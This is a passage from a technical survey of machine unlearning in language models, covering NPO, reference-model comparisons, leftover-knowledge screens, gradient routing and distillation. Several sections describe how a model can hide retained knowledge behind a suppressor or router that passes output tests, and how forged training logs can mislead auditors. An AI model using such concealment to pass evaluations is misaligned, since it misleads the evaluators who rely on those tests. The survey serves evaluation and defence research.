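*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* classifies NPO as erasure, but Shone and Dunlap treat it as a way of hiding answers. Part of the disagreement is over definitions. The first paper's definition of erasure covers only what prompts can recover with the weights fixed, while Shone and Dunlap ask whether the facts remain in the network. An NPO model could meet the first definition and still have the facts in its weights.

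The definitions may not explain everything, because Shone and Dunlap's test of full answers doesn't change the weights either. If an NPO model ranks the right answers first when it isn't asked for a letter, changing the form of the question is enough to recover the knowledge, which would then count as concealed even under the first definition. This depends on whether NPO models were among the 14, which 新智元 doesn't specify.

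The two studies also tested different models. The lie detector paper unlearned hazardous knowledge from Qwen2.5-7B and Zephyr-7B, and its results differed between them, with only a partial drop on Zephyr. Shone and Dunlap tested public models that had unlearned cybersecurity. NPO can block a few answers or ruin the model, depending on its settings and how long a developer runs it, so the same method can affect a model's knowledge differently.

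The tests may also differ in what they can detect. The readout compares activations across the answer options. If NPO greatly increases the activity of some neurons, it could disrupt this comparison while leaving the facts in the weights. The increase would have to affect some options more than others, because an equal shift would not change which option ranked first.

Someone could test this explanation by turning those neurons down in the Qwen model and running the readout again. If the readout recovered, the knowledge would have been in the model all along. Making the same change to a model that never had the knowledge would show how much of the recovery had some other cause.

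On current evidence, NPO often leaves a good deal of knowledge in the weights. Łucki and colleagues partly restored an NPO model's answers by removing directions, and recovered more by finetuning on ten examples. The gain after training on school mathematics also supports this conclusion. None of these tests recovered all the knowledge, and the rest may have been erased, hidden better or lost in the general damage that NPO caused.

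### More than one explanation can fit

A more general objection to explaining unlearning by a model's internal mechanisms is that more than one explanation may meet the usual standards. To test this, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks on simple logical functions and kept them small enough to list every candidate explanation.

One study found that several circuits, meaning subsets of a network's connections, could each reproduce the network's behaviour, and that a single circuit could have several interpretations. Interventions didn't identify a single explanation either, because more than one algorithm could match the network's responses to internal changes, and the same algorithm could match different parts of the network.

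This is another failure of identification. It occurred even though Méloux and colleagues had the complete weights, because the standards for a good explanation were too loose to select just one. Their paper refers to a proposal to require explanations to meet several complementary criteria, which might narrow the choice.

The choice of neurons as the basic unit is also open to dispute. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, argue that neurons are sparse, predictable and easy to describe. In the model they tested, keeping only the most active 7.8% of neurons in the parts they studied increased prediction error by 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same increase in error in 23 open models and found that larger models need more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about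 20 times as many neurons per word or word fragment as the smallest. Larger models may therefore be harder to explain in terms of a few neurons.

These objections weaken claims about how a method hides knowledge. If restoring one group of neurons brings the answers back, restoring a different group might too, and then neither result would show where the block is. Similarly, "backdoor" may be only one of several descriptions that fit the same experiments.

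An evaluator can prove that a model still has knowledge without determining exactly how the model hides it. Suppose an evaluator can make model B print 7351 either by deleting its gate or by changing the list of names that the gate blocks. These edits support different explanations of how B hides the number, but either one proves that B has it, because neither edit contains the digits. A small, general change that restores many specific answers is also proof that the model still has them, provided that the same change doesn't produce those answers in a model that never learned them.

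Claims that knowledge is absent are much more vulnerable to error. If an evaluator disables a plausible suppression mechanism and no answers return, another mechanism could still be blocking them. In the ILU-RMU model, removing the refusal direction worked as intended but recovered none of what the model had lost, while removing a different direction recovered more than half of it.

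## Can a model be compared with one that never learned the material?

Researchers usually judge unlearning by comparing the model with one that never learned the forget set, which shows what the model would have got right anyway. A lower score on the forget set is therefore not always better. Yoon and colleagues point out that a model retrained without that material may still give partly correct answers about the forgotten subject, while a model that refuses every question scores close to zero and behaves nothing like the retrained one.

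Evaluators seldom have a model that never learned the material. Retraining one without it is costly, and the developer may no longer have the original data or software. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a request to remove a fact or an ability may not identify any training examples to leave out.

Yoon and colleagues accept a substitute if the evaluator states what it is and how it falls short. It could be a smaller model retrained in full, or a copy saved just before the model saw the material. If the model learned the material during finetuning, the developer can repeat that stage alone without it, which often takes little compute. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (Lanyon, Finke and colleagues, 2025) reports that finetuning a small Llama model on TOFU took about ten minutes.

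### One dataset, many models

Training is partly random, so models retrained without the material differ from one another. A model should therefore be compared with the distribution of these retrained models, and a difference from any one of them matters only if it is larger than the differences among them.

The model that a developer starts from also varies by chance. Lanyon and colleagues trained image classifiers with 75 random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in a run, and applied each unlearning method ten times to every classifier. If an evaluator trains I models and unlearns each one J times, the variance of the average score is

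(1/I) · (V_train + V_unlearn/J),

where V_train is the variance due to training and V_unlearn is the variance due to unlearning. Repeating the unlearning on a single trained model reduces only the second term. This is a serious problem for SSD, a method with no randomness of its own. In a corrected version of SSD, accuracy on the forgotten category had an average variance of 455 across training seeds, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points. A test on one trained model could make the method look excellent or useless. Scores for retrained models usually varied less.

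### A reference for invented facts

Yang and Yeung could build reference models because they used small models and invented facts. They took nine open models from five families, with up to 1.7 billion weights, and used five random seeds for each, making 45 cases. In each case they taught a base model eight facts about made-up subjects, mixed with ordinary text, then tried to remove four of the facts and keep the other four. The reference model went through the same training without the four facts to be removed. Without the facts to keep, a developer could succeed just by going back to the base model.

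Knowledge was scored as −ln p nats, where p is the probability the model gave the right answer. A lower score means the model gave the right answer a higher probability, and a difference of one nat is a factor of about 2.7 in probability.

To measure how much chance affected the reference, they retrained it three times in one case from each family. In the middle family, 90% of the differences on individual facts were within 0.93 nats, a factor of 2.5 in probability. In Qwen, the noisiest family, the same limit was 2.92 nats, a factor of about 18, although none of these models had ever seen the facts.

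### Matching the reference on the wrong questions

Researchers often judge an unlearned model by how closely its output probabilities match those of a reference model that never learned the material, using the phrasings from training. Yang and Yeung tested models that did well on this comparison with new phrasings of the same facts, and the resemblance to the reference did not hold. On average, the models scored 2.82 nats below the level for facts they had never learned, which means they gave the right answers about 17 times too much probability. Retraining noise on single facts can't explain this gap, because the average covers 948 fact scores and has a confidence interval of 2.48 to 3.16 nats.

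This weakens one of Yang and Yeung's conclusions. They argue that good unlearning restores the model's earlier probabilities instead of just making the answers less likely, and they report that two restoring methods ended about twice as close to the reference as gradient ascent and NPO. But they measured closeness on the phrasings used in training. One of the two methods, KL reversion, trains the model to match the base model's output on the forget set. It often left facts that new phrasings could reveal, and none of its models passed Yang and Yeung's final test.

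A test can also be too strict. Yang and Yeung's first certificate used fixed thresholds. To pass, a model had to show no sign of the forgotten facts in new phrasings and score 0.5 nats or less on the kept facts. It also had to relearn the forgotten facts and end up within 0.5 nats of the original trained model's output on other material. Only 3 of 820 unlearned models passed, which might suggest that almost no unlearning works.

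But the never-learned reference passed in only 1 of the 45 cases. Even the original trained model, which had lost nothing, met the threshold for kept facts in only 4. Its median score on those facts was 1.2 nats, above the 0.5 limit, because the brief training had not taught them well enough. The relearning threshold was also unrealistic, since further training on facts the original model already knew usually moved its output by more than 0.5 nats. Yang and Yeung found these problems only because they ran the reference through their own test.

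### A check for leftover knowledge

The check for leftover knowledge, which Yang and Yeung call a screen, was the part of the certificate that worked. It needs the base model but not the reference. The evaluator compares the four forgotten facts with 16 similar facts that no model has seen, using only phrasings held out from training. Because some facts are easier to guess, the evaluator subtracts the base model's score on each fact from the unlearned model's. General damage to the model should raise these differences for both groups. If they are significantly lower for the forgotten facts, the model probably still holds some of that knowledge.

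The screen needs enough comparison facts to detect anything. It ranks all the facts by their results and calculates how often the forgotten ones would rank that low by chance. With four forgotten and four comparison facts, the forgotten facts can occupy 70 different sets of places in the ranking. The strongest possible result, with the forgotten facts in the four lowest places, has a p-value of 1/70, or about 0.014.

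That would be enough for a single model at the usual limit of 0.05. An evaluator who tests 20 models at once needs a stricter limit, because each test is another chance of a false alarm. With the correction that Yang and Yeung used, the smallest p-value must be no more than 0.05/20, or 1/400, before the screen can reject any model. Four comparison facts can never produce such a small value, even if every model remembers everything. With 16 there are 4,845 possible arrangements, so the smallest p-value is 1/4,845. In general, m forgotten facts, n comparison facts and K models require

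C(m + n, m) ≥ K/α,

where C(m + n, m) is the number of arrangements and α is the usual limit, here 0.05. Meeting this condition makes rejection possible but doesn't guarantee that the screen will notice a small amount of leftover knowledge.

The screen rejected none of the 820 models when it used four comparison facts, and 498 when it used 16. Eight facts would have met the condition, and adding more takes little effort because the evaluator only has to ask more questions.

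Yang and Yeung then tested the screen on models whose knowledge they already knew, using phrasings they had kept sealed until that point:

| Model | Still holds the forgotten facts? | Cases in which it passed the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Original trained model | Yes | 0 of 45 |
| Never-learned reference | No | 44 of 45 |
| Router | Yes | 10 of 45 |
| Suppressor | Yes | 28 of 45 |

A rejection is therefore good evidence that a model produced by ordinary unlearning retains some of the knowledge. A pass is much weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone, because only 28% of the 322 unlearned models that passed could be shown to be within 0.93 nats of the level for facts they had never learned.

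### Passing with the knowledge intact

The suppressor is the original trained model with a fixed penalty on the words of the forgotten answers. Yang and Yeung subtracted 10 from those words' scores before the model converted its next-word scores into probabilities. The screen rejects a model only if it makes the forgotten answers too probable, so making them too improbable goes undetected. Yang and Yeung added other output tests, including one that required the forgotten facts to score close to the reference's level. The suppressor still passed every output test in 12 of the 45 cases.

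The suppressor passed when the penalty happened to bring its answers to about the right level. Most of these cases were in the Qwen and OLMo families. The Qwen references varied most between training runs, so Yang and Yeung had to allow Qwen models to differ more from their references. They used the same penalty for every model, and a developer who adjusted it for each one would probably pass more often. A relearning test would detect the suppression, because the suppressor still has the facts and starts giving them again at once.

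The router works more like model B's gate. It sends any question that names a forgotten subject to the base model and every other question to the trained model. The screen rejected the router in 35 cases, but only because its results for the forgotten facts didn't match its results for the comparison facts. The results for the forgotten facts were exactly zero, since those answers came from the base model itself, while training had slightly changed the results for the comparison facts. If the router had also sent the comparison questions to the base model, the screen would have found no mismatch.

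Yang and Yeung treat the router as an example of a general limit on what a finite set of questions can show, though they don't state it as a theorem. As in Santos-Grueiro's theorem, a model could answer every question on a fixed list as the reference would and reveal the forgotten facts only in response to other questions. Knowing how the developer altered the model would rule out many such possibilities, and the argument doesn't settle what white-box access or randomly chosen questions could achieve. Because of this limit, Yang and Yeung offer their test only for models made by ordinary unlearning methods, not for models designed to beat it.

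For their final test, Yang and Yeung replaced the fixed thresholds with ones based on the reference's own scores and how much they varied between runs. Of the 820 models, 38 passed, spread over 15 of the 45 cases. But 29 of the 38 were Qwen models, which had the most generous allowance. When they applied the strictest family's allowance to every model, only four passed. A noisy reference makes the test easier to pass, even though the evaluator then knows less about what a never-learned model would do.

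### Choosing a model without the reference

Suppose an evaluator wants to choose, from several unlearned models, one close to the reference, but nobody has trained the reference. The evaluator knows how each model scores on the forgotten facts, how far its output is from the original model's after it relearns them, and how the original model scores on facts it never learned. Yang and Yeung prove that a reliable rule for choosing exists if and only if these observations determine τ*, the score the reference would get on the forgotten facts.

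If the evaluator can work out τ*, the rule is to discard every model that scores below it and choose the remaining one that ends closest to the original after relearning. Otherwise, by the reasoning behind Luo and colleagues' identification criterion, two situations with different values of τ* give the same observations, so any rule leads to the same choice in both, and that choice is wrong in at least one.

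Each half of the theorem depends on an assumption that Yang and Yeung acknowledge is strong. The first half assumes that, among models that have forgotten enough, the one closest to the original after relearning is also close to the reference. The second half assumes that the two situations have no acceptable model in common. Otherwise, the same choice could be right in both. Yang and Yeung also acknowledge that being able to observe these quantities doesn't make the assumptions true.

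The evaluator can work out τ* from the scores on facts the model never learned, if the forgotten facts are equally hard to guess. Yang and Yeung's formal statement of this condition mistakenly equates the original model's scores on the two kinds of facts, although that model has learned one kind and not the other. For the forgotten facts, the condition should use the reference model's scores instead.

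The invented authors in TOFU don't meet this condition. TOFU's retrained reference model scored about 0.5 to 2 nats on the forgotten answers and about 8 nats on new questions it had never learned. The screen rejected all 16 unlearned models in each of three runs. A model that reached 8 nats on the forgotten answers would be much worse at them than a properly retrained model, so Yang and Yeung's procedure does not certify any.

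*Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) also found that TOFU's retrained model reveals a considerable part of the forgotten material. It often answered correctly even when the answer seemed hard to guess, perhaps because the forgotten questions resemble the ones it trained on. A model that had never seen the forgotten authors would therefore probably have produced some of the "leaks" that Gupta and colleagues counted on TOFU.

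Yang and Yeung suggest a way to tell how guessable a fact is without training the reference model. The evaluator gives the base model the supporting evidence in its prompt and measures how much worse it still does than the original trained model. In an experiment with facts that ranged from easy to impossible to infer, this estimate had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the true gap between the reference and the original model. The estimate showed whether the never-learned facts were a suitable comparison, but it didn't help predict how well the procedure would choose among the unlearned models.

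### Can unlearning reach the reference?

Many unlearning methods, such as gradient ascent and the basic form of NPO, calculate their changes from the forget set alone. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) calls these methods local and argues that they can't reliably reproduce a retrained model. This is because developers train language models in stages. Two models that went through the same stages in different orders have different weights, and local unlearning can make them differ more.

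Gradient ascent can push two models further apart even when both should end up like the same retrained model. Suppose each model has a single weight θ, the right answer to a forget-set example is y, and the model's error is (θ − y)². Each step of gradient ascent moves θ away from y by 2η(θ − y), where η is the step size. If the two models start with different weights, each step multiplies the gap between them by 1 + 2η. With η at 0.05, the gap grows 117-fold in 50 steps, so at least one of the models can't match the retrained one.

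Yu and colleagues prove this for gradient ascent on linear models with more weights than training examples. After enough steps, the difference between two such models' predictions on new data grows exponentially. The theorem has little bearing on practical unlearning, because running gradient ascent for long ruins a language model. It also assumes that both models have the same target, but retraining in different orders may produce different targets.

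Their experiments avoid both problems. They finetuned five Llama and Qwen models in four stages, which taught general instructions, TOFU's fictional authors, mathematics and refusals of unsafe requests. They made four versions of each model, each with the refusal stage in a different position, then tried to unlearn the refusals. The other three stages always came in the same order, so all four versions had the same target.

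The versions diverged within a few steps. In Llama-3.1-8B, one pass of gradient ascent lowered the average log probability of the refusals by 14.9 if the model had learned them first and by 2.9 if it had learned them last. In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method, unlearning was slowest for the version that had learned the refusals last. For some models, the effect of unlearning on mathematics scores differed by more than 20 percentage points between versions. The versions therefore could not all be close to a retrained model, but Yu and colleagues did not compare them with one, so the results do not show which was closest.

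The order of training also affected how far forgetting spread beyond the targeted text. Yu and colleagues taught Llama-3.2-3B two wordings of each unsafe reply, along with a refusal, and then used gradient ascent to unlearn one of the wordings. In two of six training orders, the other wording also became less likely than the refusal. In the other four, only the targeted wording declined. Whether gradient ascent removes knowledge or only suppresses it may therefore depend partly on how the model was trained.

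The impossibility result doesn't cover methods that also use a retain set, which include RMU and many practical versions of NPO. It also doesn't cover methods that prepare for unlearning during the original training.

### Telling an unlearned model from a retrained one

Brimhall, Mathew and colleagues (2025), in *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?*, define the comparison as a game. An adversary chooses the training data and the forget set, and receives the original model. A challenger then makes an unlearned model and one retrained without the forget set, and presents them in random order. An unlearning method achieves "computational unlearning" if no adversary with realistic computing power can tell which is which noticeably better than chance. The adversary sees the models' weights in one version of the game and only their outputs in the other.

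Brimhall and colleagues played this game with four unlearning methods for image classifiers. The adversary guessed correctly more than 60% of the time at every size of forget set, and always when the forget set was a whole category. The unlearned models' outputs tended to be closer to the original model's than a retrained model's were. Some methods also overcorrected, and their models scored lower on a standard test of whether a model was trained on particular data than models that had never been trained on it.

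If training is random, an unlearning method with no randomness of its own provably cannot pass. The adversary applies the method to the original model and checks which of the two models matches the result. This attack requires the original model, which outsiders seldom have.

Failing the game in this way isn't evidence of leftover knowledge. If a developer "unlearns" by retraining from scratch with a published random seed, an adversary could repeat the run and recognise the result, even though the retrained model never saw the forget set. A program that stores its examples in a list can pass without any randomness, because deleting an entry leaves exactly the list that would exist if the entry had never been added.

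Another of their results concerns differential privacy, a technique that uses random noise to limit how much any one record can affect an output. If a developer left the model unchanged and added enough noise to its answers to hide whether it had trained on the forget set, the answers would be useless. The adversary can choose nearly all the training data as the forget set, so the noise would have to make a trained model look like an almost untrained one. This result doesn't rule out adding noise during training.

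### The same weights from different data

Even with a model's complete weights, we may not be able to tell what data it was trained on. Model A, the office directory with entries for Ann and Ben, could come from a developer who never had Cleo's extension or from one who entered it and later deleted it. Both histories leave the same table, so nobody can tell from the table which one happened.

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argue that the same problem arises with neural networks. At each training step, the software calculates how each example in a batch would change the weights, then applies the average change. Different batches can have the same average. For example, changes of 2 and 4 to a weight average 3, and so do changes of 1 and 5.

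A dishonest developer could use this to fake a training log, which records the batch used at each step and the resulting weights. The developer replaces each batch that contains the unwanted example with another that would have changed the weights in nearly the same way. Thudi and colleagues call this forging. The edited log seems to show that the model never trained on the example, but the developer hasn't changed the model.

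Their proof relies on large batches having similar averages. If the changes from individual examples have a total variance of σ², the average for a batch of b examples falls within ε of the overall mean with probability at least

1 − σ²/(bε²).

Two batches that each come within ε of the same value are within 2ε of each other. Thudi and colleagues conclude that a developer who can choose the batch size and collect unlimited data can expand almost any training set into one that is forgeable with entirely different data. This holds for any nonzero error the checker tolerates, however small.

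This threat is less serious than it may seem. Batches resemble each other most when individual examples have little effect on the average, so forging is easiest when there is least to unlearn. Thudi and colleagues suggest that such training may leak less about particular examples. The checker also restarts from the recorded weights at every step, which stops small errors from accumulating, so someone who really trained on the substitute batches might end up with quite different weights.

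The practical evidence is also limited. Thudi and colleagues forged individual training steps for a small network that recognises handwritten digits, with errors of about one in a million for batches of 1,000. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) found that existing forgeries differ enough from the original changes for a checker to detect them easily. In theory, infinitely many batches may produce exactly the same change, but finding one made up of permissible data is harder.

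Thudi and colleagues are still right that different training histories can produce identical weights. They conclude that an outsider can audit a claim of unlearning only by checking whether the developer ran a particular procedure, which makes training records important evidence.

This limit applies to claims about a model's past, not to what someone could recover from it now. Two identical sets of weights hold the same information, so if nobody can recover Cleo's extension from model A's table, it makes no difference to an attacker whether the number was ever there. People who want a model to be free of hazardous knowledge only need to consider its present weights. Someone with a legal right to have their data removed may also need to know how the developer produced those weights.

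## Can training be designed so that removal is known?

A developer can control training so that certain knowledge never enters the model, or enters only a part that the developer later deletes. An evaluator who can check the training process then has a reason to believe that the knowledge is absent, besides having failed to find it. The evaluator has to check the process because a finished model's weights don't reveal its training history.

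Medical researchers use randomised trials for a similar reason. If patients choose whether to take a drug, those who take it may be healthier to begin with, and no later analysis can fully correct for differences that nobody measured. Assigning the drug by coin toss prevents patients' health from influencing who is given it. Controlled training similarly rules out a model like B, the directory program with Cleo's extension behind a gate, because an extension that never entered the program can't be hidden there. But a trial depends on patients taking the pills they are given, and each way of controlling training also depends on an assumption that someone has to check.

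### Leaving the material out

The most direct approach is to filter the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes models with 6.9 billion weights, trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or word fragments), with and without documents related to dangerous biology. The researchers used a language model to list key terms from the 24,453 documents in WMDP's biology forget set. Their stronger filter dropped every document containing at least two of these terms, or 8.4% of documents in the main stage of training. A weaker version used a small classifier to restore about half the documents flagged in the final stage. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

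O'Brien and colleagues also had to improve the test, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions. In one version, they hid the options from the models and compared the probabilities they gave to each answer. On this version, the filtered models scored no better than chance, while their general knowledge was about the same as the unfiltered model's.

They then finetuned the models on the forget set for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much finetuning as models with safeguards added after training. Finetuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid the added safeguards but didn't improve the filtered models' scores, as we would expect if the filtered models had no hidden knowledge to recover.

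This resistance has limits. The longest finetuning runs took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors, so a serious attacker could easily use more computing power, though O'Brien and colleagues think good training data would be harder to get. Their models were also fairly weak, because the team stopped training once the unfiltered model reached about 50% on the original biology questions.

Filtering mainly assumes that the filter has high recall, meaning that it catches nearly all the unwanted documents. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) put the recall of O'Brien and colleagues' filter at 98% and its precision at 44%. It misses one hazardous document in 50, and more than half of what it removes is harmless. Measured recall also depends on accurate labels, because a hazardous document that nobody recognises as hazardous doesn't count as a miss.

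A fixed miss rate may become more serious as models grow. Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that the number of harmful documents needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as the model and its training data get larger. If the training data grows tenfold and the filter stays the same, about ten times as many hazardous documents get through. Unwanted passages also often occur inside otherwise harmless documents, as *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) points out.

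Test scores can't fully settle whether the filter missed anything. O'Brien and colleagues also trained models on deliberately false documents about dangerous biology, and this often raised the filtered models' scores. False documents shouldn't teach correct facts, so the researchers suspect the models learned to exploit patterns in the test.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of the ordinary training data and applied gradient ascent at intervals during training to suppress medical knowledge. At one billion weights, their model needed over 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as a model trained with filtering alone. This could be useful protection, but it complicates relearning tests. If training can make a subject harder to learn than it is for a model that never saw it, slow relearning doesn't prove that the knowledge is absent. It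 is also harder to argue from the training design that the knowledge is absent, because the medical text used for suppression has influenced the weights.

### Confining the knowledge to parts that can be deleted

When a filter misses a document, the whole model learns from it. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a way to limit this damage by letting the developer choose which parts of the network each kind of data can change. Shilov and colleagues' version, selective gradient masking (SGTM), reserves a small part of every layer for the unwanted subject. In their largest model, that part was 64 of 4,096 neurons and one of 32 attention heads, which combine information from different words.

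Training then depends on how the developer has labelled each piece of text:

- Unwanted text runs through the whole network, but the software cancels any changes to the ordinary weights, so only the reserved weights learn from it.
- Wanted text runs with the reserved weights set to zero, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.
- Text without a clear label trains the whole network in the usual way.

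After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved weights to zero.

This approach assumes that little of the unwanted knowledge leaks into the ordinary weights. The main risk is unwanted text that is unlabelled. Shilov and colleagues measured this leakage by training models on children's stories in English and Spanish and then removing their knowledge of Spanish. In one run, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After the removal, the model predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model trained on the English stories and only 965,000 tokens of Spanish. The leakage was about 0.7% of the unlabelled Spanish. With data filtering it would be 100%, because the model learns normally from everything the filter misses.

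Leakage in the largest of these models stayed at or below 2% even when 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled. According to Shilov and colleagues, this is because the labelled Spanish makes the reserved weights good at Spanish early in training, and unlabelled Spanish then mainly changes those weights too. Their measurements of how strongly each kind of text changed each group of weights support this. Larger models leaked less, but the largest had only 64 million weights, and Spanish is much easier to separate from English than hazardous biology is from ordinary biology.

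A harder test used Wikipedia and a model with 254 million weights, from which Shilov and colleagues removed biology. They then finetuned it on a mixture of biology and other articles until it predicted biology as well as a model trained on everything:

| Model | Finetuning steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on everything, then unlearned with RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Trained without biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
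| Trained without biology, medicine, chemistry or environment articles | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

SGTM took seven times as many finetuning steps to relearn as RMU. The filtered models are a more useful comparison because they are close to models that never learned the material. SGTM relearned as slowly as the more strictly filtered one. It was also slightly worse at general text, equivalent to losing about 5% of the training compute, which could account for some of its resistance. Shilov and colleagues therefore also compared it with a less strictly filtered model, whose training they had stopped early so that both were equally good at general text. The two followed the same course late in finetuning. The models were too small for a meaningful test on WMDP, so these results cover only how well they predict text.

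Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects at once. Their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), came out of work by the company AE Studio with Anthropic. It adds a small module to each layer for every restricted subject. With four subjects, the layer's output is

core(x) + m₁·module₁(x) + m₂·module₂(x) + m₃·module₃(x) + m₄·module₄(x),

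where x is the layer's input and each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. One training run therefore gives 16 possible combinations of subjects. Roland and colleagues tested this with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, in a model with 800 million weights.

In the realistic test in Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, each batch of virology text had a 50% chance of changing the general-purpose weights as well as the virology module, because allowing some of these updates makes the model better at virology when the module is on. The paper's description of the general-purpose weights as frozen while a module learns its subject is therefore a simplification. The design doesn't guarantee that these weights contain no virology knowledge, so the amount they hold has to be measured.

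Roland and colleagues measured this by finding how far through training an ordinary model makes equally good predictions. In a small test on children's stories, a filtered model scored 0.65 on a topic it had never seen, meaning that it did as well as an ordinary model 65% of the way through training. GRAM scored 0.61 with that topic's module removed. Both scores are high because a model can learn most of what it needs to predict these stories from stories on other topics, so 0.61 is not a sign of leakage. GRAM also handled missing labels better than filtering did. When half the text in the realistic test had no label, GRAM scored 0.60 on the removed subjects, compared with 0.85 for filtering.

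GRAM resisted finetuning about as well as filtering did, but the test used only about 500,000 tokens, roughly 600 times fewer than O'Brien and colleagues used. Roland and colleagues say the test represents an attacker with limited resources. They repeated the comparison on models ranging from 50 million to 5 billion weights. The removed subjects were harder to recover in larger models, partly because the amount of finetuning stayed fixed while original training increased. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any Claude model.

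If a company only switches off the virology module on its own servers, the module's weights still hold the knowledge, and anyone who stole them could switch the module back on. This is suppression under the definitions used for unlearning. A copy released with the module deleted may achieve erasure, if the core has learned no more virology than a model trained on filtered data would.

### Teaching a fresh network

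Filtering and gradient routing require the developer to decide before training what to exclude. Distillation, which trains one network to imitate another, can start from a finished model. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, first used it in an experiment that comes close to a real version of models A and B. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model and a network with random weights to imitate the English-only model's output probabilities on both languages.

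The bilingual model and the fresh network both learned to imitate the English-only model almost perfectly. When Lee and colleagues then finetuned all three on Korean, the formerly bilingual model recovered Korean quickly, while the fresh network learned it about as slowly as the English-only model. The models' outputs had been nearly identical before finetuning, so the difference must have come from their weights. The bilingual model still had the structure it had built while learning Korean. The fresh network had been trained only on the English-only model's outputs, so little in its training would have built that structure.

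This suggests that ordinary unlearning could be made more thorough by training a fresh network to imitate the unlearned model. Lee and colleagues tried this with three unlearning methods, including RMU. The fresh networks relearned the unwanted material much more slowly than the models they imitated, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The result depended on how well the original unlearning had worked. In an arithmetic test, the model unlearned with RMU did worse than one unlearned with another method on the problems it was meant to keep, and better on those it was meant to lose. The network that imitated the RMU model was also less resistant to relearning.

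Training a fresh network is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and then repairing it by distillation. The damaged weights are

(1 − α) · unlearned weights + αβ · random noise,

where α controls how much of the old model is lost and β controls the strength of the noise. More damage gives more resistance but takes longer to repair. At its strongest, this method matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the computing. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

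The method worked less well on a realistic model. Gemma-2-2B became slower to relearn WMDP's hazardous material, but its MMLU score fell by 4.88% on average, and some other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues think the repair was too short, since it used text equal to only 0.015% of the model's original training data. In this test α was 0.25 and β was zero, so the damage only shrank every weight by a quarter. The argument that a fresh network inherits no weights therefore doesn't apply here, and the evidence for removal has to come from relearning tests.

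Even a fresh network trained to imitate another model's outputs is free of the unwanted knowledge only if that knowledge can't pass through those outputs. Research on "subliminal learning" suggests that it may. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained a language model to predict the outputs of a small random neural network, an arbitrary skill that it could not have learned from existing text. They then trained a second copy of the original language model on the first one's word lists and answers to unrelated instructions, after filtering out digits and words connected with the task. The first model's predictions accounted for 92% of the variation in the right answers, the second's for 38%, and those of a simple linear formula for 27%.

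The second model learned this skill only when it was trained on the first model's probabilities. When it was trained only on the words the first model produced, it learned the format of the answers but not how to predict them. Lee and colleagues also train on probabilities, which can leak more than the words alone.

However, Dubiński and colleagues' two models started from the same weights, and earlier work had suggested that subliminal learning needs this. Newer evidence is mixed. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that preferences for particular animals could pass between models with different starting weights, training data or architectures, though the effect was usually much weaker than when the models were the same. Among the student models with a stronger preference than any control model, the median increase was 35 percentage points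 when both models were the same and 0.8 when they differed in starting weights and data order. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between two larger models from different families.

Facts may leak in the same way as preferences. In *Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025), networks memorised a set of question-and-answer pairs. Student networks trained on the original networks' probabilities for some of the pairs also picked up information about pairs they had never seen. Nobody had tried to make the original networks unlearn anything, so the result doesn't show that unlearned facts leak. Lee and colleagues' tests on Korean and arithmetic don't rule out such leaks, because a language is far larger than a single fact such as a phone number. A better test would be to teach a model random phone numbers, make it unlearn them and distil it into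 a fresh network, then compare that network with one distilled from a model that was never taught the numbers.

### What a model can look up or work out

Keeping knowledge out of the weights doesn't stop a model from using it when someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions from the abstracts of scientific papers, and their filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. A search tool could supply the same information, although a person with that tool could also find it without the model. Adding circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles the model's activations on hazardous text, prevented the models from using the abstracts. But no model withstood an attack that combined finetuning with the abstracts.

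A model may also work out missing knowledge from harmless facts, as some unlearned models did when they rediscovered classic algorithms. A perfect filter would remove every document that states a dangerous conclusion, but it could leave all the facts needed to infer that conclusion. Training data records can therefore show that nobody taught the model a conclusion directly, but not that the model can't reach it. Anthropic acknowledges that some dangerous abilities may be too closely tied to general knowledge for any method to separate the two.

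### What an outsider needs to see

An outsider also has to know that the developer trained the model as described. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful material from their training data, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how they removed it or how they checked the results.

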